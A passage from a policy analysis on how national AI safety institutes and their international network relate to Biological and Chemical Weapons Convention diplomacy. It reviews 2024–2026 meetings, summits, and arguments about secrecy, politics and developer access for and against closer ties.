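None of this shows whether institutes contribute to work under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, has a group of scientists who advise it on AI. Such advisers serve as individual experts, so an institute chemist could join the group without being part of a national delegation.

### Who raised AI instead

At the BWC, a foreign ministry, a United Nations institute and several research groups have led the discussion of AI. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the keynote at a lunchtime event on the subject in Geneva. According to the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the event would cover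 how AI could help combat biological weapons and what this meant for the convention. The first question on the flyer was "What exactly is AI?", which suggests that the organisers did not expect diplomats to have much technical knowledge.

That event presented AI mainly as a tool for enforcing the treaty. Three days earlier, the non-governmental organisation INHR had held a session on the opposite concern, that AI and synthetic biology could help people create weapons. Its speakers came from Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the United Service Institution of India, according to INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025). They launched recommendations for governments that drew on experts from Europe, China, India, Russia and the United States. An AI safety institute would have struggled to bring together the same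 group, because China, India and Russia are outside the international network.

The treaty's support unit has also drawn on experts from outside the institutes. In November 2025 it worked with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on an online briefing about AI tools for designing molecules and organisms. The four speakers came from two research organisations, a university and SynBio Africa, according to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025). The subject may partly explain why none came from an institute, because biological design tools are specialised software for scientists and most institutes concentrate on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

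AI companies have attended the meetings themselves. INHR's group at the December meeting included Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, and Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. The group also included a researcher from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. They may not have discussed test results, but diplomats could have asked a developer in person about a model's biological risks. No one on the list represented a government body that tests models.

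### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the institutes' own international network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked like possible members, but Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that September that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS. American diplomats therefore helped to set up the network, though its members sent technical experts to the first meeting in San Francisco.

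The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The founding statement set the broad aim of speeding up the science of AI safety, but no specific goals. It suggested that members might coordinate research, share information and develop tests together.

In December 2025 members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", but measurement is also a subject on which a regulator, a university centre and a national laboratory can work together without agreeing on policy.

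The network held its most recent large meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Members demonstrated evaluation tools, discussed the difficulty of testing AI agents and marked the completion of their first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Company leaders and civil society organisations also attended. The institute's account does not mention foreign ministries or weapons-treaty officials.

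Both meetings took place alongside large machine-learning conferences, which made it easy for engineers and academic researchers to attend. Biological weapons negotiators meet in Geneva. The Working Group began a session there on 8 December 2025, within days of the network's meeting in San Diego. An expert could have attended both, but the public accounts contain no sign that the organisers tried to connect them.

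The network could still help diplomats indirectly. A delegation that wants to cite a British test needs to know whether a Korean or Canadian team would get a similar result. Common methods let institutes check this, and a finding that several of them have reproduced is harder to dismiss. But the network's joint tests have so far covered subjects such as languages, data leaks and cyberattacks, and it has not announced one on biological or chemical weapons.

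For now, the network seems to operate separately from weapons diplomacy. In 2024, CSIS advised it to decide how it would work with other international bodies. The bodies CSIS listed included the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and standards organisations, but not the bodies of either weapons treaty. The network's membership would also limit its authority at the BWC, which had 189 member states in 2025, according to CBW Events (2025). Even counting every EU country, the network represents only 35 of those states, and neither Russia nor China.

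### The AI summits

The AI summits reach more powerful people, including heads of government and ministers, but have a similar gap. Governments also choose representatives to advise on the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members*, an early list of them, names an adviser at the AI Office for the EU, the chief science adviser for Canada, and, for France, someone from the enterprise directorate that now helps to lead France's institute. Institutes can therefore get test evidence to a summit fairly easily, but the science and industry officials who carry it are not the people who speak at the BWC.

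A summit can also bring the two groups together informally. On 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit, the research organisation RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit working on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop on AI safety institutes and biology with policymakers, technical experts and people from companies. This is the clearest public example of an event designed to connect the institutes' work with biosecurity, though two non-governmental organisations had to organise it.

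Leaders' attention has since moved towards other dangers. At a meeting on AI security that France hosted in November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, gave cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of new challenges, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She also wants Japan to host a summit soon. If it does, the foreign ministry will have a reason to work more closely with Japan's institute, though probably not on weapons treaties.

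### The case for closer ties

Supporters of closer ties argue that experts on AI and experts on biological threats know too little about each other's work. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants at the Paris workshop considered better communication between the two groups essential for early warning. The participants also wanted governments to replace broad scenarios with measurable thresholds. For example, a government would decide in advance which precaution to take if a model reached a certain level of skill in a laboratory task.

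Institutes are well placed to measure those thresholds, and diplomats could ask other states to respond to them in similar ways. Suppose a delegation wants every country to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If tests showed that models could help novices with the laboratory work that follows delivery, the proposal would be more urgent, because buying the DNA would be one of the few difficult steps left. Without such evidence, the delegation would have to rely on familiar, general warnings that AI is advancing quickly.

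Organisations that work on the treaty make a related argument. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) warns that the convention's future depends on whether prevention can keep pace with biological innovation. Khotcholava's UNIDIR commentary, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), includes AI risks among the threats that new measures must cover. These are arguments for giving the BWC more scientific evidence in general, and universities or defence laboratories could supply some of it. The institutes' particular advantage is that developers may let them test models before anyone else can.

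The BWC may also offer institutes a better way to reach delegations, through a permanent arrangement for scientific advice. The convention lacks one, though states have discussed creating it for years. Scientific developments are one of seven topics that BWC members gave the Working Group (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026), and UNIDIR held discussions on scientific advice in 2026 (Lopez Conte, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026). A permanent body could regularly ask institutes for evidence, instead of leaving each delegation to find an expert. But the Working Group decides by consensus, and its final report was still a draft, in its seventh revision, in late August 2026.

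### The case against

Few people argue outright that institutes should stay away from diplomats. Most objections come from related debates about secrecy, political control and access to models.

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. The British institute already restricts who sees much of its research, and a BWC meeting is far from private. Delegates from well over a hundred countries attended in December 2025, along with 30 non-governmental organisations and research institutes (United Nations, 2025). A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could give ideas to a state that wanted a weapon. This is a good reason to keep prompts and answers out of the meeting, but a much weaker reason to withhold a general finding. For example, a delegation could cite the British institute's published chart of models' progress in writing laboratory protocols without revealing anything new.

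States could also use an institute's findings in political disputes like the one in 2022, when Russia used the BWC's procedures to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme, which both denied. If an American diplomat in Geneva quoted the US centre's biological results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, China could easily present them as an attack on a commercial rival, even if the test was sound.

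An institute's own government could also put pressure on it, as critics of the US centre fear. A foreign ministry, for example, might prefer findings that suit its negotiating position. If the institute published its methods before its results, selective use of the findings would be easier to spot, but it could do this safely only for tests whose methods are not themselves dangerous.

Developers might share less with institutes if they expected their results to reach foreign governments, just as German interest groups expect developers to share less with regulators. Diplomats cannot fine a company, but they can damage its reputation or help bring about export controls. Anthropic's presence in Geneva suggests that at least one developer is willing to discuss the subject there. But a company that speaks for itself can choose what to reveal, and it loses that choice once an institute has passed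 on its results. Access agreements could address this by letting institutes share general findings without naming the model.

Closer ties would also take time from small teams. CSIS pointed out that international cooperation requires staff time and possibly money. Korea's institute would lose a sixth of its technical evaluators for two weeks if it sent one to a session like that of August 2025. Briefing the delegation in Seoul beforehand would take perhaps a day, keep sensitive details within the Korean government, and leave the diplomats to decide what to say in Geneva.
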